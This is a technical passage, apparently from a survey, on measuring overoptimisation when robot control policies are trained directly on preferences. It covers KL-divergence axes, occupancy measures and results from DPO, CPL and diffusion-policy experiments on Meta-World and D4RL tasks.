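4. Train at several regularisation strengths, with several random seeds for each, and save a checkpoint (a copy of the network) at regular intervals. In DPO, the strength is the KL weight. In CPL, it can be the bias term or the weight on an extra term for imitating the dataset.
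5. Run every checkpoint in the simulator for a fixed number of episodes. Record the total reward, whether the arm completed the task, and the states it visited.
6. Calculate the distance from the reference policy at those states, and the preference loss on the training labels. Without the loss, nobody can tell overoptimisation from a broken optimiser.
7. Plot gold return against distance, with a separate curve for each seed.

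Hejna and colleagues ran 25 episodes every 5,000 training steps. The preference stage of one run then takes 1,500 episodes, and five strengths with four seeds each take 30,000. Each point is still noisy, since an estimate from 25 episodes has a standard error of 10 percentage points if the true success rate is 50%. They therefore averaged over eight neighbouring checkpoints, which reduces the error to about 3.5 points but flattens any peak much narrower than 40,000 training steps. Running more episodes per checkpoint reduces the error without this blurring.

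Averaging over seeds can hide a peak. If one seed's return peaks at 40 nats and another's at 80, the average curve has a lower, broader peak that neither run produced. Seeds can also be at different distances from the reference policy after the same number of training steps, so averaging at each step mixes policies that belong at different points on the horizontal axis.

### Sweeping over strength or over time

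There are two ways to get policies at different distances. A time sweep takes successive checkpoints from one training run. A strength sweep trains a separate policy at each regularisation strength and uses only the last checkpoint of each.

If distance alone determined the return, both sweeps would trace the same curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found this pattern in language models trained against a reward model. A KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner but didn't change the score at any distance, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

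A small example shows how the curves can differ. Suppose an action has two dimensions and the reward increases equally with each. 90% of the comparisons are about the first dimension and 10% about the second. The labels are noisy, so the DPO loss has a finite minimum. Early in training, the policy's mean moves nine times as fast in the first dimension. A run that finishes under a strong KL penalty has had time to fit both kinds of comparison, so its mean has moved equally far in each dimension. If both policies are 0.5 nats from the reference, and moving the mean one standard deviation in either dimension adds 100 points of return, the early checkpoint has gained 110 points and the finished run 141.

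With error-free labels, a DPO run may never converge, because the loss has no finite minimum. The last checkpoint's distance from the reference policy then depends on the KL weight, the learning rate and the number of steps. It therefore helps to plot both sweeps on the same axes, with a line through each run's checkpoints and a colour for each KL weight.

Some researchers put regularisation strength on the horizontal axis instead of distance from the reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) does this with five seeds per setting. Such a plot helps in choosing a setting, but it doesn't show how far a policy can move before its return falls, because the same strength can leave policies at very different distances in different tasks or under different methods.

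### KL divergence over a whole episode

The usual distance is the KL divergence between the episodes that the two policies produce. Write an episode as $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T, s_{T+1})$. Its probability under policy $\pi$ is

$$P_\pi(\tau) = \rho(s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states. The reference policy faces the same starting states and the same physics, so both cancel in the ratio $P_\pi(\tau)/P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)$. Only the action probabilities remain, and the logarithm turns their product into a sum:

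$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\pi \,\|\, P_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The last step averages over the action in each state, which turns the log-ratio into that state's KL divergence. The trajectory KL is therefore the expected sum of the per-step KLs. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves this chain rule for multi-turn policies, and *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (2016) derives it for Gaussian controllers.

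Because the transition probabilities cancel, the experimenter doesn't need to know them. But the expectation is over states that the trained policy visits, so the experimenter has to run the policy to sample those states. Averaging the per-step KL over states in the dataset is easier, but it leaves out what the policy does in states outside the dataset.

The per-step KL has a simple formula when both policies draw each number in the action from a normal distribution. If the trained policy has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the reference has $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$, the KL divergence for that number is

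$$\log \frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

When the policy draws the numbers in an action independently, their divergences add. The drawer arm has four numbers per action. If training shifts each number's mean by half a standard deviation and leaves the noise unchanged, each number contributes $0.5^2/2 = 0.125$ nats, so the divergence is 0.5 nats per step. If the shift is the same in every state, the divergence over a 250-step episode is 125 nats.

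The experimenter can estimate this total by adding up the log-ratios of the actions the policy sampled, or by applying the formula at every visited state. In this example, single-episode estimates from the first method average 125 nats with a standard deviation of about 16, while the second method gives exactly 125 every time. The formula is therefore the better choice whenever the policy has one.

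### Why nats are hard to compare

A total of 125 nats seems very large compared with what selection can achieve. Suppose someone runs the reference policy 1,000 times from the same start and keeps the highest-scoring episode. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the distribution of the best of $n$ samples is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats from the distribution that produced them. The bound is exact if the scores vary continuously and there are no ties. For $n = 1{,}000$ it is about 5.9 nats. Reaching 125 nats this way would take about $5 \times 10^{54}$ episodes.

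The best of 1,000 episodes may be far better than a typical one, while a shift of half a standard deviation at every step may hardly affect the return. Gao and colleagues found a similar mismatch in language models, where reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ selection. They conclude that KL is a good axis for one fixed training method but shouldn't be used to compare how much different methods have optimised. By the same reasoning, a peak in return at 200 nats for CPL and 100 for DPO wouldn't show that CPL is safer.

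The number of nats also depends on the task. With six action dimensions, the half-deviation shift adds 0.75 nats per step rather than 0.5. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026), which limits the KL divergence from the data, likewise notes that good limits depend on the number of action dimensions and the dataset size.

Total KL also depends on episode length, which can distort the plot when episodes end early. A simulated walker's episode usually ends when it falls. At 0.75 nats per step, a policy that falls after 100 steps is 75 nats from the reference, while one that walks for 1,000 steps is 750 nats away. If a policy gets worse and falls sooner, its total KL can drop, and the curve then bends back to the left. Plotting the average KL per step as well as the total shows when this is happening.

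Gao and colleagues use a square-root scale for the horizontal axis. For small changes in the policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so doubling the shift in the drawer example raises the total from 125 to 500 nats but only doubles its square root, from 11.2 to 22.4. They also found that without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so evenly spaced checkpoints are about evenly spaced on this axis.

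Two plots with the same axis label can show different distances. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, plot true return against the square root of KL for simulated walkers and Meta-World tasks. At each step, their robot usually scores 256 noisy variations of a cloned policy's plan with a learned reward model, then carries out the first action of their weighted average. The KL divergence is between those weights and equal weights, so with 256 variations it can't exceed $\log 256$, or about 5.5 nats. Because it compares weights within a planning step rather than distributions over episodes, the peaks in their plots are not at trajectory KLs.

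### When distance and behaviour come apart

A large KL divergence doesn't always mean a large change in behaviour. Suppose preference training leaves every mean unchanged and cuts the standard deviation to a tenth. The formula gives $\log 10 + 0.005 - 0.5 = 1.81$ nats per dimension, or about 7.2 nats per step for the drawer arm. The arm makes the same movements on average, with less jitter, yet its KL divergence from the reference is more than 14 times that of the arm whose means all shifted.

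Reducing action noise can also raise the return by itself. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, the cloned policy earned 898 when it acted without noise and 755 with random noise added to each action. A curve that rises with distance may therefore show only that the policy has become less noisy. Because noise affects the return, the return and the KL divergence must be measured on the same policy. Evaluation code often runs the mean action without noise, so the plotted return comes from a deterministic policy while the KL divergence is computed for the noisy one.

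A small KL divergence can also accompany a large change in true return. Suppose the arm hooks the drawer handle only if one sideways movement exceeds a threshold. The reference policy's mean is one standard deviation above the threshold, so the arm hooks the handle 84% of the time. After training, the mean is one standard deviation below it, and the arm succeeds 16% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.05 on an action scale from −1 to 1, the mean has moved by only 0.1. The two policies agree in every other state, so the KL divergence over the whole episode is 2 nats.

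| Change from the reference policy | Average KL per step | KL over 250 steps | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every mean shifts by half a standard deviation | 0.5 | 125 | depends on the task |
| Noise falls to a tenth, same means | 7.2 | about 1,800 | same aims, less jitter |
| One mean shifts by two standard deviations in one critical state | 0.008 | 2 | hooks the handle 16% of the time, not 84% |
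| Best of 1,000 episodes | at most 0.024 | at most 5.9 | only the top-scoring episode remains |

A sufficiently small trajectory KL guarantees similar behaviour. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two policies by at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. This bound is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats for the whole episode. At 2 nats it reaches 100 points and no longer constrains behaviour, and most training runs exceed 2 nats by a wide margin.

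Small changes can also build up over many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy that usually gives a simulated diabetes patient slightly less insulin than the reference policy does. The two policies' actions are close, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

### Comparing where the policies go

An alternative is to compare the states that each policy reaches. The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of its time that it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less:

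$$\mu_\pi(s, a) = (1 - \gamma)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The factor $1 - \gamma$ makes the shares add up to one, so the occupancy measure is a probability distribution. In an episode of fixed length without discounting, it is the expected fraction of steps on which the condition holds. The occupancy measure also determines the policy's return, which equals the average reward under $\mu_\pi$ up to a constant factor.

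Occupancy-measure divergence is a divergence between $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It can be KL or, as Laidlaw and colleagues recommend when the divergence serves as a training penalty, chi-squared. For KL, the chain rule splits it into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{states visited}) + \text{average KL per step}$$

In the handle example, suppose the critical movement comes early and the rest of the episode looks completely different depending on whether the arm has hooked the handle. The first part is then about 1.1 nats and the second is 0.008 nats. A plot of average action KL would put this policy very close to the reference, while occupancy divergence clearly separates them.

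Occupancy divergence still has the noise problem, because its second part includes the 7.2 nats per step from reducing the jitter. Comparing only the states visited fixes this, because quieter actions then add to the divergence only if they change the states the arm visits. Laidlaw and colleagues also use this version, and their guarantee also holds for it if the reward doesn't depend on the action.

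The drawback of occupancy divergence is that it has no formula in a realistic simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish the trained policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. If the network is trained on equal numbers of both, its ideal output is $\log(\mu_\pi/\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and averaging that output over the trained policy's pairs gives the KL divergence. The estimate is least reliable when the policies are far apart. If they never visit the same states, the true divergence is infinite, and the estimate depends mostly on how long the discriminator has trained.

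### Forward and reverse KL

The divergences above are all reverse KLs, which average over the trained policy's behaviour. Forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the reference policy's behaviour instead and can give a vastly different value.

| Reference policy | Trained policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes left or right around an obstacle, half the time each | Always goes left | 0.69 | infinite |
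| Takes an unfamiliar action one time in a million | Takes it one time in ten | 1.06 | 0.11 |
| Four action dimensions, normal noise | Same means, a tenth of the noise | 7.2 | 189 |
| Produces an ordinary episode | Produces the best of 1,000 episodes | at most 5.9 | at most 992 |

Reverse KL is high when the policy does things that the reference rarely does, and forward KL is high when the policy stops doing things that the reference often does. *ARMOR* (2026) reports both while training language models, because a policy can collapse onto a narrow part of the reference's behaviour while reverse KL stays low. The bounds in the last row are Mroueh's.

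Overoptimisation in control often involves out-of-distribution actions, so reverse KL is the more natural main axis. In the second row of the table, the policy now takes an unfamiliar action 10% of the time, which could easily ruin an episode but barely increases forward KL.

However, forward KL takes less computation. If the reference policy imitates the dataset well, forward KL is a constant minus the average log-probability that the trained policy gives to the recorded actions. *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (Shan, Fan et al., 2024) calculates it this way, which needs no simulator runs. Forward KL is also worth plotting alongside reverse KL because it rises when likelihood displacement lowers the probability of the data as a whole.

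### Policies without a usable probability

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state. When the trained policy is deterministic and the reference has a normal distribution, $\sigma$ is zero and the term $\log(\sigma_0/\sigma)$ is infinite. When the reference is deterministic, the formula divides by zero. When both are deterministic, KL is also infinite unless they choose the same action.

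Nearly deterministic reference policies also cause problems. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that the standard deviation of a cloned neural-network policy can collapse towards zero in states far from its training data, where the policy ought to be least certain. If the reference's standard deviation is 0.1 in familiar states and 0.01 in an unfamiliar one, a difference of 0.1 between the policies' means adds 0.5 nats in each familiar state and 50 in the unfamiliar one. A few such unfamiliar states can make up most of the total, so the distance jumps when the trained policy leaves the reference's data, and the size of the jump depends on an error in the reference policy.

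One solution is to give both policies the same fixed standard deviation. The KL per step is then the squared distance between their mean actions divided by $2\sigma^2$. Hejna and colleagues fix the variance in their Meta-World policies and use minus the squared distance between the policy's output and the recorded action as the log-probability, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.71. At that value, a distance of 0.2 between the means gives a KL of 0.04 nats, but at a standard deviation of 0.1 it gives 2 nats. Changing $\sigma$ rescales the axis without reordering the policies, so the number of nats is arbitrary. The squared action distance is easier to interpret, and it also works for deterministic policies.

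Diffusion policies need a different solution because the probability of an action is too hard to calculate in practice. A diffusion policy starts with random numbers and turns them into an action over a series of denoising steps. Many sequences of intermediate values can lead to the same action, and the action's probability is an integral over all of them.

When each denoising step is a normal distribution, one can still calculate the KL divergence between two policies' whole denoising sequences. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the data-processing inequality to show that the KL between the final actions can't be larger than the KL between the sequences. It can be much smaller, because two policies may produce the same actions through different sequences.

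Shan and colleagues use denoising error as a stand-in for likelihood. They add a known amount of random noise to a recorded segment, have the policy's network predict the noise, and take the mean squared error of the prediction. A low error suggests the policy is likely to produce that segment. They track the error separately for preferred and rejected segments during preference training. If the error rises for both, the policy is probably moving away from the data, even if the error on rejected segments rises faster and the preference loss falls.

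Denoising error comes from a bound on the likelihood and isn't measured in nats. Values from networks that use different noise levels are hard to compare. Like forward KL, denoising error is an average over recorded behaviour, so it can show that the policy has become less likely to reproduce that behaviour, but not what the policy does instead.

### Return, normalised score or success rate

Raw return is the most direct vertical axis, because overoptimisation is a fall in gold return. Its main drawback is that the scale differs between tasks and between versions of the same reward function. An average can also hide different kinds of behaviour. A mean of 3,000 on the drawer task could come from an arm that earns 3,000 in every episode, or from one that earns 4,000 in three quarters of its episodes and nothing in the rest. Plotting individual episodes distinguishes these cases.

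The normalised D4RL score, with 0 for a random policy and 100 for an expert, puts different tasks on a common scale. On any one task this only relabels the vertical axis, so the peak stays at the same distance. Averaging the score over tasks is riskier. If the return peaks early on one task and late on another, the average can stay nearly flat even though both policies get worse after their peaks.

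Relative change is less suitable. Shan and colleagues report $(U_1 - U_0)/U_0$ in one of their comparisons, where $U_0$ is the average success rate or return before preference training and $U_1$ is the average afterwards. This measure counts a rise in success from 20% to 30% as a 50% improvement, but a rise from 80% to 90% as 12.5%. It also uses only the start and the end of training, so it can't distinguish a run that peaked and then lost half of its gain from one that improved steadily to the same final value.

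Success rate is the easiest measure to understand, and rescaling the reward doesn't change it. But it can stay the same when return falls sharply. On Meta-World's plate-slide task, Bakshi and Bose's cloned policy succeeded in 10 of 10 runs with an average return of 1,111. One version of their planner, which searched for actions with a high learned reward, also succeeded in all 10 runs, but its average return was 662, which is 40% lower.

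Success rate is also a noisy way to detect a modest decline. If the true rate falls from 80% to 70%, the difference between two 25-episode estimates has a standard error of 12 points, which is larger than the fall. With 200 episodes per checkpoint, the standard error is about 4 points.

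## Experiments that score reward-free training by true return

No published study seems to have plotted true return against KL divergence for a control policy that learns directly from preferences. The closest experiments train a policy on scripted labels and score it in the simulator, but they report its final or best score, or plot the score against training time. Some of those scores are far below the starting policy's.

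### One diffusion policy, three regularisers

The largest falls come from Shan and colleagues' experiments with diffusion policies. They trained each policy to imitate a dataset, then trained it on preferences with a forward-KL penalty, the reverse-KL form of DPO, or no regulariser. Three tasks are from Meta-World, with 10,000 comparisons each. The other three are D4RL robot-running tasks, which use recordings from the earlier part of another policy's training ("medium-replay"). The table gives the change in success rate (Meta-World) or average return (D4RL) from the start to the end of preference training, with standard errors over three seeds.

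| Task | Forward KL | Reverse KL | No regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | +40.0% ± 3.5 | +21.7% ± 8.8 | −42.1% ± 25.6 |
| Drawer Open | +47.2% ± 3.7 | +6.9% ± 3.4 | −73.7% ± 24.5 |
| Button Press | +58.6% ± 21.6 | +60.9% ± 21.0 | −100.0% ± 0.0 |
| Walker2d | +75.4% ± 5.0 | −88.7% ± 11.9 | −95.1% ± 6.8 |
| Hopper | +64.8% ± 12.5 | −33.9% ± 17.9 | −98.4% ± 1.0 |
| HalfCheetah | +14.9% ± 1.2 | −45.3% ± 54.3 | −100.6% ± 9.4 |

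Without a regulariser, the average score fell on every task. Button Press ended with no successes, and HalfCheetah's return ended slightly below zero, so its fall exceeded 100%. Reverse KL helped on the three arm tasks and hurt on the three running tasks, although the HalfCheetah result varies too much between seeds to be strong evidence.

These relative changes are easier to judge as success rates. With forward KL, the Drawer Open policy finished at 91.3%, so it must have started at about 62%. If the other two versions started at the same level, the reverse KL policy finished at about 66% and the unregularised policy at about 16%. Button Press started at only about 21%, so its 58.6% gain is 12 percentage points.

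For Drawer Open and Walker2d, Shan and colleagues also tracked what they call implicit accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred segment had the lower denoising error. It rose during training both without a regulariser and with reverse KL, but so did the denoising errors on preferred and rejected segments. Both kinds of segment therefore became less likely, which is known as likelihood displacement. With forward KL, accuracy rose while both errors stayed close to their starting values. Accuracy isn't the loss itself, but the reverse-KL Walker2d result comes very close to the definition of overoptimisation, because the policy ranked the labelled segments better than before and lost 89% of its return.

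The table covers only the start and end of training, so it can't show whether that policy improved before it got worse. Shan and colleagues also ran 200 episodes every 5,000 steps and plotted the scores against training steps. Those plots order the checkpoints by time but don't show how far each one is from the reference policy.

### Why the two KL terms behave so differently

Write $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the policy's denoising errors on the preferred and rejected segments. The reverse-KL version computes the gap in the logistic loss as

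$$d = \rho\big[(E^- - E^+) - (E^-_{\mathrm{ref}} - E^+_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

where $\rho$ is a temperature. As in ordinary DPO, the reference terms are only a fixed offset, so raising both of the policy's errors by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

The offset still affects how training begins. At $\rho = 500$, the temperature used in the forward-KL runs, an error difference of 0.01 gives a gap of 5. Without the offset, a preferred segment that is harder to denoise by 0.01 starts with a loss of 5.0, and training has to distort the network to reduce it. The offset starts every comparison at a gap of zero and a loss of 0.693. This may be why reverse KL did so much better than no regulariser on the arm tasks.

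The forward-KL version adds the average denoising error over the whole dataset, $E_D$, with a weight $\mu$:

$$d = -\rho\big[E^+ - E^- + \mu E_D\big]$$

Raising both errors now makes the loss worse. The formula also has a less obvious consequence. Half of the segments in the comparisons are preferred and half rejected, so if they are typical of the dataset, $E_D$ is about $(E^+ + E^-)/2$. If the penalty also keeps most gaps well below zero, the loss is nearly a straight line and every comparison counts equally. Training then minimises, on average,

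$$\Big(1 + \frac{\mu}{2}\Big) E^+ - \Big(1 - \frac{\mu}{2}\Big) E^-$$

Most of the Meta-World runs used $\mu = 1$, which gives rejected segments a third of the weight of preferred ones, much as the bias term in CPL does with $\lambda = 1/3$. The D4RL runs used $\mu = 2$, at which the rejected segments cancel and the policy imitates the preferred ones. In this approximation, the D4RL half of the table compares contrastive training with something close to ordinary imitation, so it's less surprising that imitation did no damage.

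For the D4RL tasks, Shan and colleagues' method also includes a critic, a second network learned from the preferences, which filters out candidate actions that it rates as poor. The return therefore depends on both the policy and the critic, and a good critic could hide some of the harm that preference training does to the policy.

They also varied the regularisation weight $\mu$ on Door Open. Success was 77.7% at a weight of 0.75, 84.3% at 1 and 76.7% at 1.25. The unregularised policy ended at about 35%, using the same conversion as before, which is clearly worse. The evidence for a decline above a weight of 1 is weak, because each point has only three seeds and the standard error at 0.75 is 13.6 points.

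### A toy problem in which going too far is rewarded

Shan and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two penalties with a diffusion model that generates points on a plane. The training points form several normally distributed clusters. The reward of a point is its dot product with $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, so it increases steadily towards the upper right. After preference training with scripted labels, the reverse-KL model produces many points outside the clusters, while most of the forward-KL model's points stay inside them.

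In this problem, however, the points outside the data have high rewards. The point (1, 1) has a reward of 1.4 and the point (10, 10) has a reward of 14.1, so a plot of gold reward against distance from the starting model would keep rising. The example shows that reverse KL lets a model leave the data, but not that leaving is harmful. To show harm, an example would need a true reward that gets worse outside the data, as it does when a walker falls over.

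### Contrastive preference learning on six arm tasks

Hejna and colleagues used a simpler policy, a normal distribution with fixed variance, and preference training mostly worked. They used six Meta-World tasks and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to the actions in the recorded episodes. The success rate of those episodes was nominally about 50%, but it ranged from 15.6% on Button Press to 60.1% on Drawer Open.

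The table gives success rates after training on regret labels, for the datasets of 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons. "Imitation" means behaviour cloning first on all segments and then on only the preferred ones. P-IQL learns a reward model from the labels and then runs offline reinforcement learning using that model.

| Task | Recorded episodes | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
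| Bin Picking | 55.6% | 67.0% | 75.0% | 83.2% |
| Button Press | 15.6% | 21.4% | 19.5% | 29.8% |
| Door Open | 54.0% | 63.6% | 79.0% | 77.9% |
| Drawer Open | 60.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% | 79.1% |
| Plate Slide | 34.4% | 41.9% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Sweep Into | 42.3% | 50.9% | 73.4% | 81.2% |

CPL beat imitation on every task and the reward-model method on five of the six. But these numbers are the best points on averaged training curves, so they wouldn't show a later drop in performance.

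Hejna and colleagues also built smaller datasets of 2,500 segments and compared every segment with every other. This gave about 3.1 million comparisons, over 300 times the 10,000 in the larger datasets, but CPL's average success rate was 66.6%, against 67.9% with the larger datasets. The null-space argument helps to explain why. Each row of the comparison matrix is the difference between two segments, so 2,500 segments can give at most 2,499 independent rows, however many pairs the program labels. The 10,000 comparisons in the larger datasets involve different segments and can all be independent. Extra comparisons still help, because they place each segment more exactly in the ranking. When Hejna and colleagues kept 5,000 segments fixed and added comparisons, CPL improved on every task except Plate Slide.

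On Drawer Open, they varied the temperature $\alpha$ and the bias constant $\lambda$ one at a time. CPL generally performed well at every value. The defaults of 0.1 and 0.5 weren't the best, and tuning $\lambda$ could improve performance more than tuning $\alpha$. The effect of these settings was much milder than the collapse of the unregularised diffusion policies. One possible reason is that a normal distribution with a fixed variance can make the recorded actions less likely only by moving its mean, whereas a diffusion policy can spread probability in many other ways. The CPL networks also had dropout, which switches off random units during training and usually reduces overfitting.

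They tried two other regularisers. One adds an imitation term, which amounts to a forward-KL penalty. The other divides each action probability by that of a cloned reference policy, which turns the loss into a multi-step version of DPO. They found the bias term the most consistent of the three. The version with a reference policy also kept a bias term, at $\lambda = 0.75$, so the results don't show whether a reference policy alone is enough.

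On some tasks, CPL did better without the imitation stage that gives it a cloned policy to start from. Hejna and colleagues suggest that this stage helps when actions outside the data are especially harmful. On a task where such actions aren't especially harmful, distance from the cloned policy would be a poor guide to how much damage training has done.

Hejna and colleagues had much more trouble with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which they ran on a learned reward with a KL penalty. PPO was very sensitive to the penalty weight and couldn't consistently beat CPL even with 3.84 million extra simulator steps. They attribute this partly to the instability of KL divergence for continuous actions, and found it crucial to keep the policy's standard deviation at 0.5 or more. The same shift in the mean produces a much larger KL divergence when the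 noise is small, so a penalty weight that has little effect at one noise level can overwhelm the reward at another. Because PPO trains against a reward model, this result is about KL penalties in control, not reward-free training itself.

### The same loss on different recordings

CPL's results depend heavily on the dataset. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, first reran CPL on Hejna and colleagues' data with the original code. Most scores were close to the published ones, but Plate Slide fell from 61.1% to 45.3% on the smaller dataset. On the larger one, Bin Picking fell from 83.2% to 69.1%, with a spread of 21.4 points between seeds. With four seeds, differences of about ten points between methods can easily be noise.

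They then recorded new datasets for the same six tasks. Some contain episodes from a single policy that succeeds about 50% of the time, and others also include episodes from a policy that succeeds about 20% of the time. The table gives success rates averaged over the six tasks. "Dense" means that the program compared every pair of segments, and "sparse" means that each segment appears in one comparison.

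| Dataset | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL | Policy-labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, dense | 58.4% | 62.7% | 50.9% | 68.2% |
| One policy, sparse | 55.4% | 68.7% | 51.1% | 71.7% |
| Two policies, dense | 42.7% | 52.3% | 34.1% | 57.5% |
| Two policies, sparse | 44.0% | 57.8% | 40.4% | 66.2% |

CPL did worse on average than imitating the preferred segments on all four kinds of dataset. Its worst result was 1.2% on Bin Picking with two policies and dense comparisons, whereas the rerun with the original data had reached 76.0% on the same task. So training with a contrastive loss can easily do worse than ignoring the rejected segments, even with the bias term.

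Cho and colleagues attribute this to what they call likelihood mismatch: CPL treats each segment as if the optimal policy had produced it. In their version, regret is the optimal value of a state minus the value of taking the recorded action and then continuing with the policy that made the recording, $\pi_b$. They prove that

$$-\text{regret}(s, a) = \alpha\Big(\log \pi^*(a \mid s) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\Big[\sum_{l>0} \gamma^{l} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_b(\cdot \mid s_l) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid s_l)\big)\Big]\Big)$$

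The first term is CPL's score. The second lowers a segment's score if the policy that produced it later behaves differently from the optimal policy. In practice, they estimate this term from the next few recorded steps. If the recording policy wasn't saved, they assume it always takes the recorded action. This assumption reduced performance only a little on recordings from one policy, but a lot on the mixed ones.

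Their method did better than CPL in these tests, but it isn't clear that likelihood mismatch caused CPL's failure. The scripted labels came from a nearly perfect policy's value function, following Hejna and colleagues' procedure. As CPL assumes, such labels reflect each action's optimal advantage, whichever policy made the recording. With unlimited such labels, CPL should find the best policy even from mixed recordings.

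Other differences could have contributed to CPL's poor result. Cho and colleagues didn't retrain the value function on the recorded episodes, which they say may have made the labels noisier. They kept the steps after each success, which Hejna and colleagues had cut. They list dropout only for the rerun, although Hejna and colleagues had found that it helped every method. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, and without the preference loss for each run, it can't show how much of the poor result is due to overoptimisation.

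Collecting new data may be a more direct remedy. Cho and colleagues also trained a version of their method that acts in the simulator and receives new labels as it learns. They removed the bias term from this version because they expected the new recordings to correct drift towards unfamiliar actions. If the policy starts to favour a bad action, that action soon appears in a recorded segment, which is then labelled worse than another. Without any pretraining, this version reached an average success rate over five tasks comparable to that of PEBBLE, a reward-model method.

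One of Cho and colleagues' results suggests that the gold return itself can mislead. On Door Open, their policy had the highest return of all the methods but a fairly low success rate. They conclude that the task's reward function is imprecise and that the policy exploits it. They may be right, but speed could produce the same pattern. At 10 per step after success, an arm that succeeds in 39% of its episodes with 200 steps left earns an average of 780 per episode from those steps, while one that succeeds in 48% with 50 steps left earns 240. The first arm has the higher return and the lower success rate without exploiting any flaw in the reward function.

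### Fewer labels

The theory predicts that a policy can usefully move further from the reference when it is trained on more comparisons. Taranovic and colleagues tested policies trained on 50 and 500 comparisons. For each task, they recorded episodes from four policies of different quality and labelled the comparisons using the best policy's log-probabilities. The table compares behaviour cloning (BC) with CPL over ten seeds. The first row gives success rates and the others returns.

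| Task | BC, 50 labels | CPL, 50 labels | BC, 500 labels | CPL, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Meta-World tasks (average) | 46.2% | 42.9% | 57.3% | 67.6% |
| Ant | 546 | 508 | 593 | 563 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,019 | 998 | 1,085 | 950 |
| Hopper | 456 | 391 | 401 | 398 |
| Walker2d | 167 | 119 | 266 | 446 |

With 50 labels, CPL did worse than behaviour cloning on all four running robots and, on average, on the arm tasks. With 500, it was ten points better on the arm tasks and much better on Walker2d, but no better on the other three robots. Most of the individual differences are within the error margins, though at 50 labels CPL scored lower in nearly every comparison. Adding a KL term to CPL made almost no difference on the arm tasks, with averages of 42.1% at 50 labels and 67.3% at 500. This fits the result from the diffusion policies, where the reference policy did little to restrain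 training.

Another reward-free method, Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization (DPPO), did far worse. With 500 labels it succeeded in 9% of episodes on Sweep Into and 1% on Peg Insert Side, against 58% and 48% for behaviour cloning. But DPPO normally also learns from a large set of unlabelled recordings, which Taranovic and colleagues didn't give it, so the result is weak evidence about overoptimisation. It suggests how much DPPO relies on those recordings.

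### How far an update should go

Taranovic and colleagues' own method, PAWS, isn't reward-free in the sense used here, because it learns a separate model of how good each segment is. But they varied the strength of its updates directly. PAWS imitates every segment with a weight of $w = e^{A/\lambda}$, where $A$ is the segment's estimated advantage and $\lambda$ is a temperature (not CPL's bias constant). A low temperature concentrates the weight on a few segments. They measure the concentration by the effective sample size:

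$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size of ten segments is 10 if their weights are equal and close to 1 if one segment has nearly all the weight.

The effective sample size limits the KL divergence between the weighted distribution and the original one. If it is 10% of the data, the ratio of the weighted distribution to the original, averaged over the weighted distribution, is 10, so the KL divergence is at most $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats per segment. The limit is 0.7 nats at 50% and 3.0 nats at 5%.

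They tested six values between 5% and 50% on three arm tasks, with five seeds each. With 500 labels, the success rate was highest at 10% and lower at 5%. With 50 labels, the best value was much larger, so the policy did better when it stayed closer to the data. The direction of this change matches Aouad and colleagues' formula, in which the useful KL budget rises from 4.6 nats for 50 comparisons to 6.9 for 500.

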